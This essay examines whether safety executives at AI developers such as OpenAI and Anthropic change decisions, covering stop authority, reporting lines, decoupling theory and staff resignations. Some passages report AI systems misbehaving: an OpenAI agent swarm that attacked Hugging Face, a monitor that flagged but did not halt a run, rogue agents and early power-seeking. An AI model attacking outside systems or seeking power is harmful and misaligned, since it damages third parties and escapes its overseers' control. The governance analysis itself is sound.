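# Chief safety officers at AI companies: whether they change decisions, and what gives them authority

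## What a chief safety officer does, and who does the job at AI companies

A chief safety officer is a senior employee whose job is to keep a company's products or operations from causing serious harm. Airlines, nuclear operators and drug makers have long had such posts. AI developers created theirs in the 2020s, under titles such as head of safety, head of preparedness or Responsible Scaling Officer. AI developers are concerned that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or pursue aims its developers did not intend. Below, "safety executive" means anyone senior whose main or formal duty is the safety of the company's products, whatever their title.

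The title alone tells little, because the job can include any of five tasks:

- Finding risks, which means testing a model and writing up what it can do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the safety rules of the company that makes the Claude models, in-house specialists assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months.
- Advising the people who decide. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews evidence of dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations to management.
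- Setting rules, so that everyone knows in advance which findings call for which precautions. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect some of the directors.
- Approving, or refusing to approve, a model's training, its use inside the company or its release to customers.
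- Reporting to the board, ideally in an account that has not first passed through the managers whose work it concerns.

Anthropic's directors and trustees normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. They must give their own explicit approval only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to a danger that other developers' models already pose.

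A safety executive who only finds risks and gives advice can be right every time and still change nothing. Their influence also depends on whom they check, whom they answer to, and what happens when they say no.

### Builders, checkers and the power to stop

A safety executive is usually described as standing outside line management (the managers who build, run or sell the product) and checking what it does. The two sides may care equally about safety, but they have more to lose from different mistakes. A product head who holds back a harmless model visibly loses revenue and falls behind competitors, while a safety executive who lets a dangerous model through has failed at the main purpose of the job.

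That difference shrinks if the checker depends on the people being checked. The reporting line matters because the person or body an executive reports to sets that executive's pay, budget and tenure. Anthropic's rules address a small version of this problem. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can take it to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.

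Stop authority is the power to block or delay training, internal use or release unless someone more senior overrules the decision. A veto that only the board can lift is stronger than one the chief executive can lift, though the latter still forces the chief executive to overrule a named colleague. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, and the approval procedure has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

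It also matters when the power applies. A check on release alone comes late, since the company may already have been using the model internally. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's longer-term aim is the "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. The company called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Someone would have to decide whether such a document is good enough for training to continue, and a safety executive is an obvious candidate.

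Much of what a safety executive enforces is set out in a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, also from September 2026, describes how the company applied its own, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI concluded that its Astra model, if suitably equipped, could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Astra therefore became the first model to be rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under the framework, which required stronger safeguards. Under a rule like this, a safety executive still has to persuade colleagues that the model has the capability, but not that the capability matters.

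Even deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can be hard. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It matters more who makes the decision when a threshold depends more on judgement.

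Companies also write these rules themselves, and can rewrite them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version of Anthropic's policy as tying levels of capability to required precautions and committing the company to pause if it could not put the precautions in place in time. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its list on December 2, 2026. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that hurried tests are worse. That change may well have been sensible, but it also means that a safety executive who can apply the rules, but has no say over changes to them, can lose an argument without anyone breaking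 a rule. Companies' freedom to change the rules now has some outside limit, because frameworks of this type have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI points out.

### Who holds the posts

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, left in July 2026 in a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Early reports differed on what would happen to the post. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace it. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain would fill it temporarily while the company looked for a permanent successor. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our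 head of safety", with no mention of "interim" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). According to the same source, the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the policy's governance section does not name the officer or the person the officer reports to. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in October 2024.

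| Company | Post | Holder | Superior | Other job | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Head of safety | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese | None reported | July and August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | Not stated | The post itself covers research too | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan | Not stated | Chief science officer | October 2024 (appointment) |

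Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not appear in the table, and nothing follows from this about whether they have such a post.

Both companies in the table make one person responsible for both building models and checking their safety. OpenAI has a dedicated head of safety, who reports to an executive responsible for both safety and research. At Anthropic, the RSO also holds a senior research post. Neither company's safety lead is wholly outside line management, and people disagree about whether that is a weakness. A chief science officer presumably understands the models better than an outsider would and has more standing with the people who train them, but also has more to lose from a delay.

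### How influence could show

A list of posts and powers shows what the people in those posts are allowed to do, but not whether they change what the company does. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without them, so we have to rely on other evidence.

The most direct evidence that a safety executive changes decisions is a documented, dated objection to a plan that the company then changed. Even then, the objection may not be the cause, since launches also slip for engineering reasons and several people may have objected at once. A larger problem is that some influence is never recorded. Two colleagues can settle an objection in conversation, and line managers may stop proposing plans they know the safety executive will refuse. An executive with real authority could therefore leave fewer recorded objections than one with little authority.

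Formal reporting only partly fixes this. Under Anthropic's procedure, internal feedback goes with each Risk Report to the chief executive and the RSO, then to the board and the trustees. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, and the public sees a redacted version. The reports must cover models that the company has released and certain models it uses internally. If an objection stopped a model before it was released or used internally, the policy would not require a report to cover it, so the best evidence of influence could go unpublished without any breach of the policy.

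Resignations, by contrast, get press coverage. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who left publicly within about a week of each other in February 2026. In October, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, announced that he was leaving after three and a half years. According to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), he blamed the company's culture and thought that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson proposed that AI labs run like nuclear plants, according to the summary in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

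Robinson's resignation is good evidence that a well-informed insider was dissatisfied, but poor evidence about the twelve launches, because it would look much the same whether Robinson's work had changed several of them or none. If a safety executive objected to ten plans, won nine of the arguments in private and resigned over the tenth, the public record would show only the one defeat. That executive would look worse than one who never objected to anything and so had no defeats on record.

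People who stay can dissent in public too. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly agreed in 2026 with a colleague who was resigning. The State of AI, a news site, reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He kept his job, which is striking given his position. The exchange is evidence that he was free to speak, but it doesn't show whether he influenced any decision.

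Another approach is to look for decisions that go against a company's commercial interest. If a company gives up revenue or time for safety, profit alone probably does not explain the choice. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause appears to go against Anthropic's commercial interest, but the announcement does not show whether a safety executive influenced it. Amodei might have made the same decision out of his own concern for safety, or only after a safety executive had pressed him for months.

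A company's commercial interest is also hard to judge. The State of AI reported that bankers had discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion for Anthropic, and that the company's officers and directors would have to sign a statement of its risks for the US securities regulator. A company in that position has financial reasons to avoid an accident. The test can also miss a safety executive's real influence. If the executive gets a safeguard into the design early, it may be so cheap that the company never has to make a visible sacrifice.

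The remaining option is to compare companies that have the post with companies that do not. Researchers can do this statistically in industries with hundreds of firms, such as banking. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, their posts differ in almost every respect, and the disasters the posts are meant to prevent are so rare that a few years without one prove little. Companies also choose whether to create the post, and their reasons can distort the comparison. A cautious company may create one because it is cautious, and the post then gets credit for the caution. A company that has just had an accident may create one to reassure the public, which would make the post seem to go with accidents. Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to separate the possible causes. GovAI notes that the first version of the policy contained both the promise to pause and the promise to appoint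 an RSO, so if Anthropic behaved differently afterwards, the explanation could be the officer, the rules or the attitudes that produced both.

A convincing case would combine a dated objection from a named person, a change of plan at some disadvantage to the company, and no better explanation for the change. Few cases come close, which is partly why informed people still disagree about the role. Some think a safety executive changes decisions if he or she is independent of the people who build the models and has the power to say no. Others think a separate post changes little, because the company can show it to outsiders while the work goes on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. A third group thinks safety should stay with the people who build the models, because they know the models best and a separate officer makes it easier to treat safety as somebody else's job.

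## The case for an independent safety executive who can say no

People who want an independent safety executive usually assume that everyone else at the company is honest and fairly careful but has a launch date to meet. On this view, a dangerous model can be released without anybody lying if several people each read an ambiguous result a little too favorably and the person who makes the final decision never learns how ambiguous it was. The proposed remedy is someone whose pay and career do not depend on the launch, and who can gather the evidence, take it to the company's top leaders and halt the work until somebody has dealt with it.

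### How bad news gets lost

Jonas Schuett (2023), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often also run the evaluations during its training. They have strong incentives to finish quickly, so they may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. The same pressure affects how they judge safeguards. If a safety framework requires a pause whenever the safeguards are inadequate, and a pause would be extremely costly, everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. The evidence can be ambiguous enough to allow this, as it was for Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

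The result then has to reach senior management. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that managers at each level have incentives to report good news, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester's warning has to pass through three managers, and that each passes it on without softening it 70% of the time. If they act independently, the warning reaches the chief executive intact 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the time. If a safety executive instead hears directly from the testers and reports directly to the chief executive, the warning passes through only one person, and at the same rate 70% of warnings arrive intact. Real managers with the same deadline would tend to soften the same warnings, so more than 34% might get through three managers, but the missing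 ones would mostly be those that threatened a launch.

The board is even further away, because its non-executive directors work part-time and rely on what the executives tell them. Schuett notes that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

Even a fully informed chief executive has to weigh a definite loss this week against a possible harm later. Campos and colleagues expect that senior managers will often put deadlines ahead of safety if no separate risk executive challenges them. An adviser would have to persuade them before the launch date, but an executive with stop authority can delay the launch until the disagreement is resolved.

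### The three lines of defence

Many companies, especially in finance, separate these roles with a scheme called the three lines of defence. It probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s and became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would sit where at an AI developer:

- The first line builds the product and manages its risks. At a research lab this means the leads of individual projects, the managers above them, and ultimately the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer.
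- The second line helps the first with risk management, but also monitors and challenges it. It includes the risk team, under a chief risk officer (CRO) who reports both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee.
- The third line is internal audit, a team that is independent of management and reports directly to the board. The CRO tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the CRO's methods.

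Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer as RSO is unusual under this scheme, because Schuett puts chief science officers in the first line. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, could not tell from Anthropic's policy whether the RSO belongs to the first or second line.

The scheme does not give the second line a veto. Campos and colleagues want a CRO who is accountable for the risk process but does not make the risk decisions, because the people who advise on a decision should not be the ones who make it. Giving the safety executive stop authority therefore goes beyond the standard model. The best defence of this extra power is probably that it works in only one direction. An officer who can block a launch but cannot order one gets no credit for launching, and so doesn't share the builders' main incentive. But the officer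 becomes partly responsible for every model he or she approves, and may then be slow to admit that an approval was a mistake.

There is less evidence for the scheme than its popularity suggests. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. But Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk, and there do not seem to be any. The nearest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but this does not show that the risk actually fell. Studies of banks come closer to measuring the effect of a risk officer.

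### What the officer would need

Banking regulators have had to say what makes a risk officer more than a name on a chart. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, asks for a CRO with "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board", in the text that Better Regulation reproduces. For a safety executive at an AI developer, the conditions come to roughly these:

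- Access to the board. The officer needs to be able to report to directors without the chief executive editing the account.
- A separate budget and staff. Schuett relays the complaint that second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them, and an officer without testers has no way round this. At an AI developer the budget also has to include computing power, because testing a large model uses a lot of it. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk's *The office with no veto*, from August 2026, argues that safety chiefs keep resigning because somebody else controls shipping speed, computing power and their mandate. Its four examples are all people who left, so they can't show how many others stayed in similar jobs.
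- Stop authority, at least over release and preferably over training and internal use as well.
- Technical competence. A common criticism of the three lines is that the second often lacks the skill to challenge the first. Schuett found few candidates with expertise in both AI and internal audit, and a safety executive with a similar mix of skills may be just as hard to find.
- Protection from dismissal, and pay that the managers under scrutiny do not set.

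NASA's independent technical authority is an attempt to meet several of these conditions in spaceflight.

The conditions can conflict. A company that has to give its safety officer a veto may look for someone who will rarely use it. A sharp critic who can only persuade might then catch more problems than a compliant officer with a veto. The case for an independent executive therefore requires the board to have a say in appointing the officer as well as dismissing them.

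### An invented launch

Imagine a company that plans to release a model on Thursday. Its framework requires stronger safeguards if beginners using the model can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure more than 25% of the time. On Monday the testers get 22%. One of them notices that better prompts raise the figure to 31%, but on a very small sample. Repeating the test properly would take ten days.

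In the first case, the company has no safety executive. The testers' manager, who is also responsible for shipping the model, accurately writes "below threshold, further testing planned". On Tuesday a vice president shortens this to "passed". On Wednesday the chief executive asks whether anything stands in the way of the launch, and nobody speaks up. The company releases the model on Thursday. The repeat test then finishes at 29%, and the company has to add safeguards to a model that the public is already using.

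With the officer in place, Monday goes the same way, including the manager's sentence. But the officer's own staff read the raw results, and on Tuesday the officer tells the chief executive that the company does not know which side of the threshold the model is on. The chief executive would still like to launch. On Wednesday the officer withholds approval until the repeat test is finished. To go ahead, the chief executive would have to overrule the officer and explain this to the board. The chief executive decides to wait, the test comes back at 29%, and the company adds the safeguards before release.

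The two stories first differ on Tuesday, when the chief executive is told something different, but the outcome doesn't change until Wednesday, when a lack of objection no longer counts as approval. Without staff, the officer would have read "below threshold" like everyone else and signed. An officer who had staff but no power to say no would have had one day to persuade the chief executive to accept a ten-day delay over a result that was formally a pass.

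The officer would also have stopped the launch if the repeat had come back at 19%. If only one close call in five would have led to an unsafe release, the company accepts five ten-day delays, fifty days in total, for each unsafe release it avoids. That is a small sacrifice to prevent a biological attack but a large one to prevent an embarrassing chatbot answer, so the case for stop authority is strongest for severe dangers.

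### Who has proposed this for AI developers

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey took place in spring 2023, before Anthropic or OpenAI had published a safety framework. It was sent to 92 people from AI developers, universities and civil society, and 51 replied (55.4%). Respondents rated 50 statements, 20 of which were optional.

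| AGI labs should have... | Respondents | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| A board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| An internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% |
| At least two people making each critical decision | 38 | 84.2% | 2.6% | 7.9% |

Agreement averaged 85.2% across all 50 statements, so the risk officer proposal was popular, but slightly less so than average. The statement described only a senior executive responsible for risk management and didn't mention independence or a veto, whereas the internal audit statement required independence from senior management and a direct line to the board. The survey is therefore good evidence that these experts wanted someone in charge of risk, but it provides no evidence that they wanted that person to be able to stop a launch. Respondents could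 also add their own ideas, and one came close to suggesting a veto by proposing controls to keep any single person or group from deploying a system that the company's own governance had found potentially harmful.

About half of the respondents worked at AGI labs, and on average they agreed with the statements more than the academics did, so support also came from inside the labs. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew, and that abstract wording had probably raised agreement. Based on public information, none of the labs seemed to have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team at the time.

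Much of that gap remained when Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against practices from other high-risk industries. Nine developers scored 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and the Emirati company G42 and the Canadian company Cohere each scored 25% for partial equivalents. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, but only 50% for its ability to challenge management, partly because OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a developer could have a powerful safety executive whom its framework doesn't mention.

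Later proposals focus more on who would check the officer and the chief executive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) favours an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The auditors could examine release gates, how staff escalate concerns, and the controls on overriding a decision. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a reason to consider this, because signatories must make somebody responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and called for independent auditors outside the company to have effective veto power, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

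### What if the chief executive ignores or replaces the officer?

A chief executive who appoints a safety executive can also overrule that person or find a more agreeable one. Guidance from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, partly addresses this problem for chief risk officers. A firm's board or one of its committees should approve the officer's pay, and nobody should remove the officer without the board's approval. In many cases, any other disciplinary penalty should need a majority of the board, including a majority of its non-executive members. Under this guidance, the officer can still report to the chief executive day to day, but the chief executive would have to persuade directors outside management before dismissing the officer over an unwelcome finding.

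Most people who hold this view accept that someone must be able to overrule the safety executive. They want each override to be recorded with the name of the person responsible and to reach directors who can reverse it, as OpenAI's framework allows its board to do. Internal audit helps by giving the board a second source of information. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking in a model and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor outside that chain of command could take the case to the board.

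All of this depends on a board that is willing and able to resist the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but after an outcry inside and outside the company, some of the directors had to resign instead. A safety executive who has to work with senior managers every day could also easily be swayed by them. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and therefore wants external auditors and other outside reviewers to complement the internal ones. Schuett also expects regulation to be necessary eventually, because developers should not evaluate their own work.

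An outside auditor with a veto, as Amodei proposed, would be much harder for a chief executive to replace if the company could not choose or dismiss the auditor. But as Schuett notes, outsiders may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive research from them, and most audits cover only one moment. In the invented launch, an auditor who saw only the final report would have read "below threshold", so somebody inside the company would still have had to find the 31%.

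## The case that a separate safety post changes little

The officer in the hypothetical launch had testers, access to directors and the power to withhold approval. Sceptics doubt that a company with a launch date to meet would give anyone all three. They expect it to create a post that satisfies outsiders without changing the launch date. A company can do this without acting in bad faith, and sociologists have found much the same pattern in schools, hospitals and personnel departments.

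### Why organisations adopt structures that do little

The idea of decoupling comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often create a department because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have one. Having the department makes it easier to get money, staff and the benefit of the doubt, whether or not it helps with the work. Where meeting outsiders' expectations would get in the way of the work, managers keep the two apart. They leave goals vague, avoid close inspection and trust everybody to act in good faith. They also substitute goals that are easier to meet, like a hospital that aims to treat patients rather than cure them. An AI developer would be doing the same if it aimed to publish safety reports rather than to remove the dangers described in them.

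Lauren Edelman applied this idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with measures visible to judges and officials, such as anti-discrimination offices and written rules. Edelman surveyed 346 organisations and found that those closest to government tended to create such structures sooner. Closeness to government is a poor guide to how much discrimination goes on inside an organisation, so the employers were probably responding to outside scrutiny. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation answers a vague demand with a visible sign of obedience that may or may not change how it behaves. Edelman accepted that a structure could be both symbolic and effective.

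Rules for AI developers also leave room for appointments that change little. A company can take a week to appoint someone to give its board the assurance that the European Union's code of practice calls for, but it may need years to show that its risk management is adequate, if it can show this at all.

Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored do not provide for an executive risk officer, which fits the theory badly. If outsiders generously rewarded companies for having one, more companies would presumably have created the post, if only for show. Perhaps a published framework already satisfies most outsiders. If so, sceptics should be at least as suspicious of the frameworks as of the officers.

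### What AI ethics staff told researchers

The closest studies of people in such jobs cover AI ethics staff at technology companies, who often work on bias or privacy rather than catastrophes. *Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, draws on interviews with "ethics owners", the employees made responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They had to work within three beliefs that their companies already held. The first was that clever, well-meaning engineers can sort out ethical problems without much outside help. The second was that such problems have technical fixes, which favours tools and checklists. The third was that the market limits what a company can do, so it was hard even to raise an ethical proposal that would lose a lot of money.

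For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. They found that companies often acted only in response to outside pressure such as bad press, and that employers often didn't reward people for responsible AI work, which some did on top of their official jobs.

Ali, Christin and colleagues studied technology workers with the task of building ethics into products. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) they report that policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled, and they describe several reasons:

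- Teams organised their work around product launches, so ethical concerns competed with a date.
- Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to put into a metric.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026 could have had a similar effect.

The workers therefore had to rely on personal influence and charisma instead of formal powers. That made raising a problem risky, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* does acknowledge that individual workers can prompt change.

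These studies agree, but they rely on what people said about their own jobs. People whose companies ignored their advice may be more willing to talk to researchers, and none of the studies compared these companies' products with those of companies that had no ethics staff. A supporter of independent safety executives could also accept every finding, since these workers lacked exactly the powers that supporters ask for. Sceptics would answer that companies withheld those powers deliberately. In their view, the power to stop a launch restricts a company more than any other, so a company that wants the appearance of oversight will create a post without it.

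### Robinson's argument against trial and error

David Robinson helped build the public part of OpenAI's safety work. Besides overseeing the launch reports, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, on October 3, 2026.

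Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He acknowledged that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). But this approach depends on learning from failures, which grow as the models become more capable, and eventually one may be too large to recover from.

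He pointed to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI accidentally let loose a swarm of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI then strengthened its defences, but they soon failed again. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm but did not shut the model down, and that somebody ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. A safety officer without the authority to stop work is in much the same position as that monitoring system, able to detect a problem but not to act on it.

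Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working and wrote that they tried to make good choices. But 华尔街见闻 quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, none of them had practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, preventing a reactor from melting down or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. He said they were so rushed that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes.

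If Robinson is right, a new safety executive might do little good. OpenAI already had a framework and published reports, and he doesn't claim that they were a sham. His complaint is closer to what Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), call the decoupling of means from ends, where people carry out a policy faithfully but it does too little to achieve the goal. A safety officer could fully enforce such a framework and still not make the company safe.

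The News International took the essay to mean that the problem is culture rather than a missing rule, and that regulations and new laws will not be enough. Robinson does want rules, however. Josh Marshall watched the journalist Ezra Klein interview him and wrote in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* that Robinson's basic argument is that government regulation is required. The two accounts are compatible if Robinson thinks regulation is necessary but not sufficient. He also thinks the pressure for safety has to come from outside the companies. If he is right, an internal appointment will not supply it.

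His remedies are more ambitious than a new post. He wants AI developers to borrow methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He also wants a new science that can ensure models behave safely when nobody is watching, developed before anyone builds much stronger ones. These proposals are compatible with having safety officers, and the industries he admires employ many of them, but they suggest that an officer working alone among people rushing towards the next launch is a poor substitute for those industries' other safety practices.

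An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Constantin, OpenAI also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models.

OpenAI's recent conduct supports that answer better than the statement does. In the same week, it cancelled the planned launch of its Astra model because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. It had also stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, The News International reported. A company that kept its safety tests purely for show would have launched the model anyway. Robinson could reply that the company was, as usual, correcting itself after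 something had gone wrong, but Astra's problem appeared in testing, before the model reached customers.

Marshall describes Robinson as a conduit between the teams that built the models and the public. The accounts of his essay don't indicate that he could stop a launch, so his experience is better evidence of the limits of writing safety reports than of what an officer with a veto could achieve.

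### How a weak post could make things worse

Some sceptics think a safety post that changes nothing can still do harm, because other people become less careful once they believe somebody is in charge of safety.

The best evidence that officials make this mistake comes from American courts. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases to see how often judges counted an employer's anti-discrimination policies or offices in its favour without asking whether they worked. Judges did this more often over time, and they were more likely to do it when they had to rule on something that nobody could observe directly. The chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe is even harder to observe, so regulators may be tempted to check whether the company has a safety officer instead. Investors have a similar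 problem, since they can easily confirm that a company has a head of safety but have little way of knowing whether anyone listens to that person.

Colleagues' reactions could do even more harm. If engineers catch 80 of 100 hazards, an officer who catches a tenth of the rest reduces the number that get through from 20 to 18. But if the engineers start to rely on the officer and catch only 75, an average of 22.5 get through, which is more than without an officer. Even then, an officer who caught half of what the engineers missed would cut the number to 12.5. The argument therefore applies only to weak posts, and a company could respond by strengthening the post instead of abolishing it.

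Researchers have found that banks with a chief risk officer took more risk in derivatives, which false reassurance might explain. The idea that a chief safety officer falsely reassures AI regulators, investors and engineers remains an inference from other fields.

### Can a symbolic post gain power?

Even if a company creates a safety post for show, the person who fills it may take the job seriously, hire others who do, and quote the company's own promises back to it. *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes a similar process, which Tim Hallett observed at an American elementary school and called recoupling. Rules about accountability had existed mostly on paper until a new principal began to enforce them. The teachers' routines changed and the school fell into turmoil.

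*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, offers broader evidence from the field that Edelman studied. The study covered 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared ways of bringing more women and Black people into management. Diversity training did little. The broadest gains came after employers made somebody responsible, through dedicated staff, a committee or a plan with goals. Training and mentoring also worked better at workplaces that had done this.

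That counts against the view that such posts are always decorative. But the employers chose what to adopt, so their commitment may explain some of the gains. The managers could also be counted every year, so an officer who achieved nothing could not easily hide it. By contrast, when an AI company has had no disaster, its safety executive might be excellent or just lucky.

AI companies' safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and regulators have since built on them. A safety executive can now sometimes appeal to the law, not just to the company's word. Edelman's work suggests a less hopeful reading, in which lawmakers have adopted the companies' own idea of what counts as careful. Which reading is right depends on whether regulators require results or only documents.

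### Who leaves and who stays

The public complaints come mostly from people who left, and their views may not be typical of safety staff. Suppose a company has 100 safety employees, 20 of whom think their work changes nothing. If 10 of those 20 resign publicly, but only 4 of the other 80 do, about 71% of the public resignations would come from people with a view that 20% of the staff held.

People also leave for different reasons. Among those who quit in February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", while Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). Jan Leike's 2024 complaint that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025) fits the sceptics' case much better.

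Some of those who left may have disagreed with the chief executive. Asked why so many safety researchers had gone, Sam Altman gave roughly this explanation, saying "My vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Such disagreement would make the leavers less representative. It would also support the sceptics' case, because a safety executive who reports to such a chief executive may have trouble getting a hearing.

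Robinson fits this explanation less well than most. Marshall notes that Robinson came from outside Silicon Valley and the circles most worried about AI catastrophe, and was sceptical of such fears when he joined in 2023. He changed his mind on the job, though Marshall suspects that anyone who spends three years at a company absorbs some of its assumptions.

If people who find the pace intolerable keep leaving, the remaining staff will be more content with it, and a company that surveyed them could get reassuring answers without having changed anything.

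## The case for leaving safety with the people who build the models

If separate safety posts are weak because companies give them too little power, companies could either give them more or make safety the duty of someone who already has it. At an AI developer, the heads of research decide how to train a model, how long the work may take and which experiments get computing power. People who hold this third view want them to answer for the model's safety too, because nobody else can do as much about it.

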